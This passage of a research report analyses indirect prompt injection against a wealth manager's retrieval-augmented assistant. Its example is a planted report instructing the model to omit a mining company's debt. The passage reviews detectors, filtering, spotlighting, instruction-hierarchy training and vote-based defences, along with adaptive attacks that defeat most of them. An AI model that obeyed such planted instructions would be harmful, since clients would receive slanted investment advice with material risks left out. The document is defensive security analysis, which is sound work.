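| Chen and colleagues | Yes, hidden | Yes, hidden and visible | Included, but the planted result always came back |
| Wang and Saxena, test of three models | No | Yes | No, the headline was in the prompt |
| Wang and Saxena, false news and commands | Yes | Yes | No, the text was in the prompt |
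| Rizvani and colleagues | No | Yes, hidden | No, the system received the altered headlines |

None of these studies measured how often a system follows an instruction to leave out a risk. The test with altered company names comes close, because the changes make the software miss a story that a person can still read. Earlier evidence is mixed: Bing Chat followed such an instruction in the Greshake tests, but the model in *Publish to Perish* did not.

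### Why a client believes the answer

If the attack works, the client reads in the wealth manager's app that demand for lithium is growing, that prices swing widely, and that Larkmoor is the lower-risk choice because its extraction costs are low. The answer cites an analyst's note, a news article and the Larkmoor report, and ends with a reminder that investments can lose value.

The client has already trusted this firm with their savings and sees its name at the top of the screen. They may not know that the assistant searches the public web, or that a stranger wrote one of its sources. If they found the same report through a search engine, they would at least see an unfamiliar website's name before reading the conclusion.

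Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people making estimates and forecasts generally gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, many people preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had performed better. Together, these findings suggest that a client will trust the advice until they notice an error, and they may never notice one in the Larkmoor answer.

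A citation adds to this trust because it makes the statement look checked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were chosen at random. Those who opened the citations reported less trust, although sceptical people may have been more likely to open them. The questions weren't about participants' own savings, and people might check more carefully when their retirement depends on the answer.

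Citations have also been unreliable in practice. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined answers from four search assistants of that time. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Newer systems may do better, but better citations wouldn't necessarily protect the client here, because the analyst's note does discuss lithium demand and the Larkmoor report does describe the company's costs as low.

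Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence about how convincing a manipulated answer looks. A model that didn't know about the attacks rated the credibility of each answer from 0 to 1. Answers that endorsed the planted product averaged 0.39, compared with 0.79 for the rest, so a careful reader might notice that something was wrong. But on consumer technology questions, the models that had written the manipulated answers rated them 0.61, while the outside model rated them 0.30. A firm that asked its assistant to check its own work would therefore get too favourable a result. Human readers might rate the answers differently from either the outside model or the models that wrote them.

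### Why a missing risk is harder to notice than a false claim

If the answer falsely said that Larkmoor had no debt, the client, an adviser or the assistant's own software could check that claim against the company's accounts, but they have no such claim to check if the answer never mentions debt.

The difference can be stated in terms of two sets. Let A be the claims in the answer and M the facts that a client needs for the decision:

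- The false claims are the members of A that are untrue. A reader can find them by checking A one claim at a time.
- The omissions are M \ A, the members of M that are missing from A. A reader can find them only by already knowing, or working out, what belongs in M.

Suppose the Larkmoor answer contains 12 claims, each with a citation that supports it. A program that checks citations will give the answer a perfect score. It would have given the same score if the assistant had added a supported claim about the company's debt. Someone who knows how to judge a mining company would ask about debt, but people often use an assistant because they don't know which questions to ask.

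The assistant also has to reduce five long passages to a few paragraphs, so a missing fact doesn't by itself suggest manipulation. Even a reader who later finds the filing may assume the assistant omitted the debt as unimportant.

The general warning at the end makes the gap even harder to see, because the client sees that the answer discusses risk and may not notice that it omits the specific risk that distinguishes Larkmoor from its competitors.

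### The same answer with and without an adviser

A client who uses the app alone may buy the shares the same evening. If they ask a follow-up question about Larkmoor's risks, the retriever might return the filing, but it could also return the planted passage with its instruction to leave out the debt. The client would be more likely to learn about the debt by checking the company's accounts outside the assistant, but the answer gives them no particular reason to do so.

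If the firm sends the answer to a human adviser first, the adviser will know more than the client and may remember Larkmoor's debt, notice that one source is an unknown website, or object to putting a large part of a pension into one mining company. That objection would protect the client even if the adviser never discovered the manipulation.

An adviser can also make the attack more effective by passing on the answer without checking it, because the client now has the word of a professional as well. Let a₀ be the chance that the client accepts the assistant's answer alone, a₁ the chance that they accept it from an adviser, and d the chance that the adviser notices the problem and stops it. Review makes the client safer only if:

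(1 − d) × a₁ < a₀, or equivalently d > 1 − a₀/a₁

If a₀ is 50% and a₁ is 90%, which are invented values, the adviser must stop more than 44% of bad answers for the client to be better off. An adviser with time to read the company's accounts might easily do that, but one who has to approve dozens of well-written answers in an afternoon might not, especially if they check only the sources the assistant cites.

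Existing evidence gives little idea of the value of d. The 15 people who reviewed altered README files all missed the planted step, but they weren't financial advisers and nobody had asked them to look for an attack. Turrin, who knows the subject of the RWA.io report well, recommended it without knowing about its hidden text. Neither case tests whether a professional would notice that advice to a particular client leaves out a risk.

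### The publisher's liability

In August 2000, Mark Jakob faced a loss because he had bet against Emulex shares and their price had risen. He sent a false press release through Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had worked, claiming that Emulex was under investigation, that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Several news organisations repeated the story. Wang and Saxena, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), report that Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes.

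Jakob made about $240,000 from his trades. The SEC sued him for fraud in *SEC v. Jakob*, and in a separate criminal case a court sentenced him to 44 months in prison. The case shows that American law can apply to someone who never deals with the investors they deceive and who leaves others to spread the false information. It would be a close precedent if the Larkmoor attacker published a false claim about the company's debt and then sold shares at a higher price.

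Jakob's case is a less exact precedent for a hidden instruction, since his statements were plainly untrue. But Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, also covers statements that mislead by leaving out an important fact. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker used the assistant to produce such a statement. The prosecutor would still have to show how the hidden text led to the answer the client read.

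The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires people who publish investment recommendations to disclose their conflicts of interest. Under the same regulation, it can be manipulation to buy a security, promote it through the media without properly disclosing that interest, and profit from the effect on its price. The Larkmoor attacker's undisclosed shareholding could therefore matter even if every visible sentence in the report were true.

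Official sources can carry hoaxes too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a paper on how a fake news article changes AI forecasts, cites a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in 2015. Someone filed it on EDGAR, the SEC's database of company documents, and Avon's shares rose 20% that day. A licensed feed of filings could have delivered the offer to the wealth manager's assistant, and it would have looked authentic.

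### What the firm owes its client

The wealth manager didn't write the planted instruction, but it chose the assistant, connected it to the public web and put its own name on the answers. In the United States, an investment adviser must act in the client's best interest. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of that duty, an adviser should investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An answer that left out Larkmoor's heavy debt would be incomplete.

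Brokers have similar duties when they recommend an investment to an individual, and they must supervise the staff and systems that make these recommendations. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, reminded them in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker that bought its assistant from a software company would still have to supervise the assistant's use.

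European rules address automation more directly. A firm that gives investment advice through an automated system must still assess whether the advice suits the client, and using the system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

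The firm might reply that its assistant gives only general information and warns clients to consult an adviser. Whether this defence works depends on how the answer is worded and how the firm uses the client's details. General remarks about lithium mining might not count as personal advice, but telling a client near retirement that Larkmoor is the low-risk choice for part of their pension comes much closer to it.

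In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline pointed out that the correct rules were on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another. The decision doesn't bind financial regulators, but the wealth manager would face the same difficulty if it argued that the client should have opened the filing.

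The client can't bring a claim until they learn that the answer left something out, which may not happen until Larkmoor fails to repay its loans. Firms generally have to keep records of their advice, so the answer may survive. But if the firm hasn't also kept the passages that the assistant retrieved, it may be impossible to tell whether a planted instruction caused the omission or the model wrote a poor summary.

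## Screening documents before the model reads them

The wealth manager can screen a document when it enters the collection and again when the retriever selects its passages for a client's question. One check at entry protects every later client, while screening at retrieval has far fewer passages to examine and can take the question into account.

### Checks when a document enters the collection

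The crudest control is to limit which sources the assistant searches. If it searched only the licensed feed and the analysts' notes, a stranger's web page couldn't reach a client directly, but the assistant would also lose the regulators' notices, newspapers and company websites that only the public web supplies. The firm might instead approve a list of sites and exclude hosts that accept files from anyone. That list wouldn't keep out the Larkmoor report if an analyst saved it to a shared folder, or a hoax in an official database, such as the false offer for Avon on EDGAR.

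A record of origin, stored with each passage, lists the passage's address and date, the person or program that admitted it, and a fingerprint of the file (a short code calculated from the contents). The record lets the assistant label a saved web report as a web report rather than the firm's own research, but it doesn't block anything by itself. If somebody later discovers a bad file, staff can use the fingerprint to find and delete every identical copy.

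Software can find hidden text by running OCR on each page as displayed and flagging words that appear only in the extracted text. Legitimate scanned documents pass because their transparent text layer repeats the visible words. OCR makes mistakes, so the firm has to tolerate small differences between the two texts. At roughly 20 seconds per file, the speed in Liu and Ming's tests, one machine would need about 230 days to check a million documents, but only 28 hours to check 5,000 files from the open web.

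Cleaning software deletes hidden elements and invisible characters whether or not they are malicious. *ResumeShield* reports tests of such steps on a system that, when undefended, obeyed the planted instruction in all 72 altered documents. Stripping the markup alone left 24 of those instructions working, and deleting only phrases that looked like instructions left 44. With all three of the paper's filtering steps, 12 still worked. Because the undefended system obeyed every planted instruction, these figures mostly reflect how many got past the filters, and a real model might have ignored some of them.

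Each of these checks depends on where a file came from, whether a person can see its text, or whether it contains familiar phrases. If the attacker prints an unfamiliar instruction in ordinary black type, the extracted text matches the displayed page and there is no hidden text to remove. A false statement that Larkmoor has repaid its loans gets through for the same reason. Visible commands were also the most common attacks to survive every defence in Guo and Wei's tests.

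### Detectors that look for instructions

To catch a visible instruction, the operator needs a detector that evaluates what the text says. The detector is a classifier, usually a language model, that scores each passage by how closely it resembles an attack. It flags every passage that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean text.

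Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built a test from 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except for an instruction planted in one of them, so a detector can't succeed by learning differences in topic or layout. Most of the instructions came from real websites that a browser agent had visited. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested detectors on 659 examples written by a language model, each with a question and a retrieved passage.

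| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | Clean text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | BrowseSafe++ | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | BrowseSafe++ | 97% | 15.1% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small trained detector | BrowseSafe++ | 94% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | BrowseSafe++ | about 77% | 3.8% |
| Rai's detector | Rai | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | Rai | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Protect AI's detector | Rai | 88.8% | 7.0% |
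| Llama Guard 3 | Rai | 43.7% | 45.9% |

The BrowseSafe++ rows are for pages in Markdown, a plain-text format close to what a RAG index stores. Their detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, which is possible because half the pages contained an attack. The two detectors that the researchers trained had an advantage because their training and test examples came from the same source. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, was still much cheaper to run, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models.

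The detection rates in BrowseSafe++ are probably higher than an operator would see in use. The researchers had three language models check each page from a live website twice, and counted it as an attack only if at least four of the six votes agreed. This excluded attacks that such models tend to miss. About 96% of the instructions were also explicit. Converting pages from HTML to Markdown reduced detection of three kinds of attack, including instructions to override a preference, by roughly 14 to 16 percentage points, but reduced detection of open commands to ignore earlier instructions by only four. Larkmoor's instruction is closer to a preference override than to an open command.

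A separate detector can help even when the model itself can recognise an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

Rai also tested his detector on 300 passages of false claims written to mislead, taken from PoisonedRAG, and it flagged two. Before training, the same model flagged 14%, so learning to recognise instructions seems to have made it less likely to flag anything else.

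### One poisoned passage in 100,000

A false-alarm rate of 1% would beat every detector in the table. Whether it is low enough depends on how rare the attacks are. Let π be the share of passages that are poisoned, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean passages that it flags. The chance that a flagged passage is really poisoned is:

P(poisoned | flagged) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

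Suppose one passage in 100,000 is poisoned and the detector catches 95% of poisoned passages. If it also flags 1% of clean passages (f = 1%), the chance that a flagged passage is poisoned is about 0.095%, or one in 1,050. The table shows the result for an index of a million passages, ten of them poisoned, with a reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag.

| False-alarm rate | Clean passages flagged | Poisoned passages flagged | Reviewer's time |
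|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150,000 | 9 or 10 | 5,000 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 333 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 34 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 39 minutes |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than eight weeks to clear the queue and would see a real attack about once a week. Few people would still be reading carefully after a thousand false alarms. A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching every attack would add less than one real case to a queue with 10,000 false alarms. For about half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to roughly the share of documents that are poisoned.

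The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found affected pages at close to that rate. *BrowseSafe++* provides a real example of the problem. The browser agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages over roughly a year, and a list of suspicious phrases supplied another 549,000. After removing duplicates, the researchers confirmed an attack on 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of those left. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those 58,036 pages, about nine in ten of its flags would have been false alarms by the researchers' standard.

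The firm could skip the reviewer and withhold every flagged passage automatically. Losing even 1% of an index could do harm, because the losses may be concentrated in certain kinds of passage. If the detector tends to flag the wording of risk warnings, it will remove the passages that a client considering Larkmoor most needs.

### Why research reports are a hard case

Honest documents can also contain instructions and recommendations that readers are meant to follow. An analyst might tell readers to exclude one-off charges when comparing producers, to treat a forecast with caution, or to prefer companies with low costs. A detector trained on crude attacks may learn to treat commands as suspicious, which would explain why the first Prompt Guard flagged 69% of Rai's clean examples, many of which were documentation and how-to text.

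Rai tried to distinguish legitimate uses of a sentence from attacks by giving his detector the client's question along with the passage. He built 120 pairs in which the same sentence was legitimate in one passage and an attack in the other. His detector judged both correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for Protect AI's and 9% for Prompt Guard. But the question added little on the full test, where his detector did almost as well without it, catching 98.7% of attacks and flagging 3.8% of clean examples. He didn't test financial documents, where he expects dense instruction-like text to make the distinction harder.

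The question may also help less in the Larkmoor case than in Rai's pairs, because advice on how to compare lithium producers belongs in an answer about lithium, whereas a command to delete files does not. The planted instruction differs from the analyst's mainly in who wrote it and why, which the sentence itself doesn't reveal.

Long documents are also harder to screen because each passage checked is another chance for a false alarm. If a clean report has 60 passages and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The operator can run fewer checks by splitting the report into longer passages, but *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions in long documents, found that this generally led to more missed attacks as well as fewer false alarms. No detector it tested balanced the two well at any passage length.

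A threshold chosen on one kind of text may also fail on another. When *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set thresholds using messages typed directly to a model and then applied them to documents, Protect AI's detector flagged many harmless documents. The wealth manager would therefore have to set its threshold on its own research notes and filings, using a collection it already knows to be clean.

### SearchInject: deciding which pages enter the prompt

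Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, moved the check to the point where a search has returned candidates but the model has not yet received them. Their software scores the best 100 pages for a question on three signals. Relevance, r, comes from the retriever. Search abuse, a, measures signs that somebody has built the page to rank well, such as repeated search terms or copied text. The third signal, i, estimates how likely the page is to contain an instruction. A formula combines them:

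s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

The researchers fitted b and the β weights to examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The last two terms let abuse and instructions count differently on a highly relevant page. The software withholds any page that scores above about 0.974 and replaces it with the next candidate, until it has ten pages or runs out of candidates. The researchers chose that threshold to withhold at most 0.5% of the clean pages in a calibration set.

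They tested it on 5,183 scientific abstracts, with 300 questions and four kinds of planted page. With keyword search, the planted page reached the top ten in 94.1% of cases without the defence and 15.8% with it. The other two retrievers gave similar results, with a relative reduction of 83–84% for all three. Ordinary search results hardly changed, and the largest loss in ranking quality was 0.0018 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. The software wrongly withheld 0.59–0.65% of clean pages, slightly more than the target. The researchers point out that an average like this can hide repeated errors against one publisher. The firm would therefore have to check that the software wasn't repeatedly withholding the same analyst's notes.

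Each signal performed much worse on its own. Screening only for instructions let 42% of planted pages through. Screening only for abuse let 14% through but reduced ranking quality by 0.11, presumably because legitimate pages on the right subject also repeat the words of the question.

Zhou and colleagues measured whether planted pages reached the model, not whether the model obeyed them. They also ran a smaller test with two language models, but neither clearly followed a planted instruction even without the defence, so the test could not show whether the defence reduces successful attacks. They developed and tested the defence on the same four kinds of page, none of which was adapted to evade it, and did not include a modern embedding model. Some kinds of instruction got through more often than the average suggests. With the retriever that combined two methods, 27% of pages with business-intelligence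 requests and 35% of those asking for research assistance remained after screening.

The researchers also tried adding a marker of each page's simulated source. With it, the software caught every planted page in the calibration set. But the marker effectively revealed which pages were planted, so they left it out of the main test. Whether a realistic record of origin would help remains untested.

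### MINE: keeping only the text that fits the question

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, don't try to recognise attacks at all. Their software splits the retrieved text into pieces of about a sentence, keeps those that best fit the question and discards the rest. It looks for a set of pieces C′ that maximises:

−½ ln(1 − sim(q, C′)²) − 0.4 × Var(C′)

Here sim(q, C′) is the cosine similarity between the question and the average embedding of the set, and Var(C′) measures how far the pieces lie from that average. The first term falls from 0.51 at a similarity of 0.8 to 0.02 at a similarity of 0.2. The second term penalises a set whose pieces are about different things. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the software gives each piece a weight, adjusts the weights in small steps and keeps the pieces with the highest weights, 5 from a short text or 40 from a long one.

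The researchers tested three open models on factual questions with five fixed kinds of attack. On texts averaging about 4,000 words, the models followed the planted instruction in 73–87% of cases without a defence and in 0.4–1.6% with MINE. On clean short texts, one model answered 92.5% of questions correctly without MINE and 92.2% with it. In a test on the smallest model, removing the penalty for scattered pieces raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 12%.

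Phan and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew the method and all its settings. It succeeded in 4.8% of cases on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, where the share of correct answers fell to 65%. The other defences they tried either let more attacks through or left the model unable to answer most questions.

### When the poisoned report is relevant

SearchInject assesses whole pages, and the Larkmoor page is relevant to the client's question. The page doesn't need repeated keywords or copied text, so the abuse signal may be weak, and the software would have to rely on detecting the instruction. MINE has an advantage here because it can discard one sentence and keep the rest of the report. In the invented retrieval example, the instruction alone had a similarity of 0.22 to the client's question, so MINE would probably drop it.

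A relevance filter only works when the planted instruction is off topic. Phan and colleagues distinguish injection, which changes the model's task, from poisoning, which changes the answer and is therefore always on topic. The five fixed attacks gave the model a different task from the one the user wanted. The Larkmoor instruction falls between injection and poisoning, since it tells the model how to describe a lithium producer to someone asking about lithium. A false claim that Larkmoor has no debt is even harder to filter out, because a relevance filter might rank it near the top of the evidence.

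The filter could also remove true and relevant sentences. In MINE's tests, a single sentence contained the answer to each question. A decision about a pension depends on facts the client didn't ask for, and a sentence about loan repayments may have little similarity to a question about lithium mining. If MINE discarded that sentence, the client would get an answer that left out the debt, even though no model had obeyed a planted instruction. Neither study tested questions of this kind.

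### How published defences fared against adaptive attacks

Fixed attacks are an easier test of a defence than attacks adapted to it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past eight defences more than half the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, some against planted instructions and others against users who try to make a model break its rules. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but against adaptive attacks most failed more than 90% of the time.

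| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A detector screens the text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A detector trained to raise fewer false alarms | 71% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt marks text by source or repeats the user's request | Above 95% each |
| MetaSecAlign | Training teaches the model to resist | 96% |
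| MELON | Software compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% against an attacker who knew the design |

Only 2% of the fixed attacks in the same benchmark had succeeded against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Many of the texts that got past detectors looked harmless, so a detector could have caught them only by wrongly flagging much more clean text.

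The automated attack on detectors received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, whereas the Larkmoor attacker publishes once and gets no feedback. Nasr and colleagues justify this advantage on the grounds that security research normally assumes a well-informed attacker with ample computing power, because it aims to find out whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. The 90% figures are therefore a poor estimate of the Larkmoor attacker's chances, but the near-zero figures are no better, since an attacker can download several of these detectors and practise in private.

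Combining defences makes fixed attacks succeed less often. Ahmed and colleagues combined a filter on the user's message, a rule that ranks the operator's instructions above retrieved text, and a check on the answer. Together these cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless inputs. The success rate is an average that includes attacks typed by the user, which don't arise in the Larkmoor case. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and found that adaptive attacks still got through.

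Later adaptive tests have found lower attack success rates, but the rates are still seldom low. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence for a small Qwen model. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done best against fixed attacks, failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

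*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with attacks meant to extract secrets from the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a program that checked each answer before delivery allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a program can search for a password it knows. It would not catch the effect of Larkmoor's instruction, which makes the model leave something out, because the answer contains no forbidden text.

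Current models remain vulnerable when an attacker can keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original instructions from real websites succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against five other models.

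In the BrowseSafe++ results, adapted attacks that changed only the model's answer succeeded more often than those that made it change something else, such as a file. The success rates were 41% and 8% against Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5. These results are the best evidence so far that benchmarks built around theft and deletion understate the risk of slanted advice. Larkmoor's attack also targets the answer, but the researchers didn't test an instruction to omit a financial risk.

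### The Larkmoor report meets the controls

Suppose the attacker has put the report on a document-sharing site and the wealth manager uses all of these controls. The table compares the report described so far with two variants the attacker might try.

| Control | Hidden instruction | Same instruction in plain view | False claim that the debt is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of sites | Blocks the web copy | Blocks the web copy | Blocks the web copy |
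| Comparison with the drawn page | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Removal of invisible text | Usually deletes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Detector | May catch it if it survives | May catch it, among many false alarms | Almost certainly misses it |
| SearchInject | Uncertain for a relevant report | Uncertain for a relevant report | Probably admits the page |
| MINE | Depends on how closely it fits the question | Depends on how closely it fits the question | Probably keeps it |

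The comparison with the drawn page should catch the hidden instruction before it reaches any model. In the chain of conditions, this check brings P(X | I) close to zero for every client. The firm has to check the analysts' shared folder as well as web downloads, because a saved copy of the report would bypass the approved list.

If the attacker puts the instruction in plain view, the firm depends on the detector and on the person who reviews what it flags. With a 1% false-alarm rate, that person has to clear thousands of honest recommendations and could easily miss the planted one, which appears in a well-written report on a relevant subject.

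The false claim has a good chance of reaching the model whenever the retriever returns it. Larkmoor's filing could contradict the claim if the retriever also returns the filing and the detector hasn't flagged its risk warnings as instructions.

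## Limiting what a retrieved document can change

If the Larkmoor passage passes every filter and enters the prompt alongside the client's question, the wealth manager can still mark it as untrusted, reduce the influence of any single passage, restrict what the assistant can do, or check the answer before the client reads it.

### Marking retrieved text as data

The easiest of these measures to apply changes only the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) called it spotlighting. The operator's software alters the retrieved text in a recognisable way, and the standing instructions tell the model never to take orders from text altered that way. The simplest version puts a marker before and after each passage. Another inserts a special character between all the words to remind the model throughout the passage. The most drastic version converts the passage into a code, which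 works only if the model can decode it without mistakes.

The mark that spotlighting adds to retrieved text is, like a role marker, only a cue to the model. On the GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat it with adaptive attacks.

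*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes a stronger separation. Software turns all untrusted text into a picture, without filtering or rewording it, before the model receives it, because models respond differently to instructions in images than to instructions in text. The defence doesn't protect against attacks that are already images, which is a serious gap for sector reports full of charts. It would also show Larkmoor's hidden instruction in ordinary type, since it works from the extracted text. If the wealth manager gave the model a picture of the original page instead, white text on a white background would disappear.

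### Training a model to ignore instructions in documents

Developers can also teach the distinction during training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ranked the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything returned by a tool such as a web search. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it agreed with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to answer as if it weren't there. For web pages, they simplified the rule and taught the model to ignore every instruction on the page. The largest improvement they highlight, 63%, was in keeping the operator's instructions secret, which is a different problem from slanted advice.

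*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits the model's input into one field for instructions and another for data. A program builds the prompt and deletes anything in the data that imitates the markers between the fields. The researchers trained the model on examples that had stray instructions in the data field and a correct response that ignored them. Simple handwritten attacks almost never worked on the trained models, but automated searches for attack text still often succeeded.

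Several of the same researchers then developed *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). For each poisoned example, they trained the model to prefer a response that ignored the planted instruction over one that obeyed it. Attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, even when they were more sophisticated than those used in training. Meta later released larger models trained this way, called MetaSecAlign, which also failed against most of the adaptive attacks. *ASIDE* changes the model's design as well, by rotating the embedding of every token in the data, so that the same word has a different internal representation in a document than in an instruction.

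These results come mostly from small or old models, and current models fail far less often in their developers' own tests. But a model still has to recognise an instruction before it can ignore it, which is harder when the attacker words the instruction as an editorial note.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, point out that methods that separate instructions from data assume the attacker's text contains an instruction, so they do nothing against a false claim that Larkmoor has repaid its loans.

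### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence against both planted instructions and false claims. The model answers the question several times, each time with only one retrieved passage or a small group of them in its prompt. Software then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer written from it, because the model never reads it while writing the others.

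Suppose the client asks whether Larkmoor has heavy debt for its size, and the retriever returns five passages, one of them planted. Each passage that addresses the question counts as one vote, and the planted passage counts as a no.

| Clean passages voting yes | Clean passages voting no | Clean passages that don't mention it | Yes to no, with the planted vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 to 1 | Yes, guaranteed |
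| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 to 1 | Yes, guaranteed |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 2 | Tie |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 to 1 | Tie |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 1 | No, the false answer |

Let v₁ be the number of clean votes for the leading answer, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and k′ the number of passages the attacker controls. The leading answer is certain to win if:

v₁ − v₂ > k′

With one planted passage, a lead of two clean votes is enough for the leading answer to win, because the attacker can add one vote to the runner-up but can't take any away from the leader. This holds whatever the passage contains, and even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the defence. A certified guarantee is therefore stronger than a low attack success rate, which covers only the attacks people have tried.

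The guarantee protects the answer the clean passages support, which may be wrong, so Xiang and colleagues count a question as certified only if the answer is also correct. They calculate the certificate from passages they know are clean and a reference answer they know is right. The wealth manager has neither when a client asks a question, so the assistant can't attach a certificate to its reply.

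The researchers tested RobustRAG with ten passages per question from Google Search, one of which the attacker could replace. The table gives the range of results across two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and the different ways of combining answers.

| Task | Result with no attack | Guaranteed result with one malicious passage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 78–81% correct | 69–71% correct |
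| Short answers about recent news | 61–71% correct | 31–38% correct |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 53–62% correct | 26–36% correct |
| Written biographies | 62–71 points out of 100 | 39–51 points out of 100 |

In tests with planted instructions and PoisonedRAG texts, the attacks succeeded 37–100% of the time without the defence and at most 15% with it. The models tested are old, so these percentages may not carry over to current ones, but the counting argument doesn't depend on the model. The defence made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. This is less than ten separate readings might suggest, because each prompt was much shorter.

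Xu and colleagues list RobustRAG among the few defences that researchers have tested against attackers who know how the defence works. They also warn against ranking certified accuracy against attack success rates, since the two measure different things. Certification covers one known question at a time, whereas the Larkmoor attacker needs to mislead only some of the clients who ask about lithium. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues survey, only two address attacks on unknown future questions or records, and both deal with protecting private data.

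### When only one source covers Larkmoor

Voting works only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues note that otherwise even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the guarantee disappeared.

A single planted passage can put the Larkmoor case below this limit. If the company's filing is the only clean source on its debt, the vote is tied one to one. In the invented retrieval example, the planted passage pushed the filing out of the top five, so there might be no clean vote. The attacker's report could also supply two of the five passages, which would give it two votes unless the firm limits each document or publisher to one.

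The firm could give the filing more weight than an unknown website. Xu and colleagues describe RA-RAG, which weights sources by credibility and so would favour the filing if it conflicted with a single unknown website. But Luo and colleagues observe that such methods treat a publisher's identity as a sign of reliable content, and an attacker can add text to a reputable publisher's page.

### When the answer is long prose

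A client's question about a pension needs an answer several paragraphs long, and software can't simply count votes among answers like that. Two answers may make the same point in different words, or agree on costs but disagree on debt.

RobustRAG has two methods for such answers. One extracts keywords and short phrases from each separate answer, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them without any passages. A keyword survives if the number of answers containing it is at least:

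μ = min(α × n, β)

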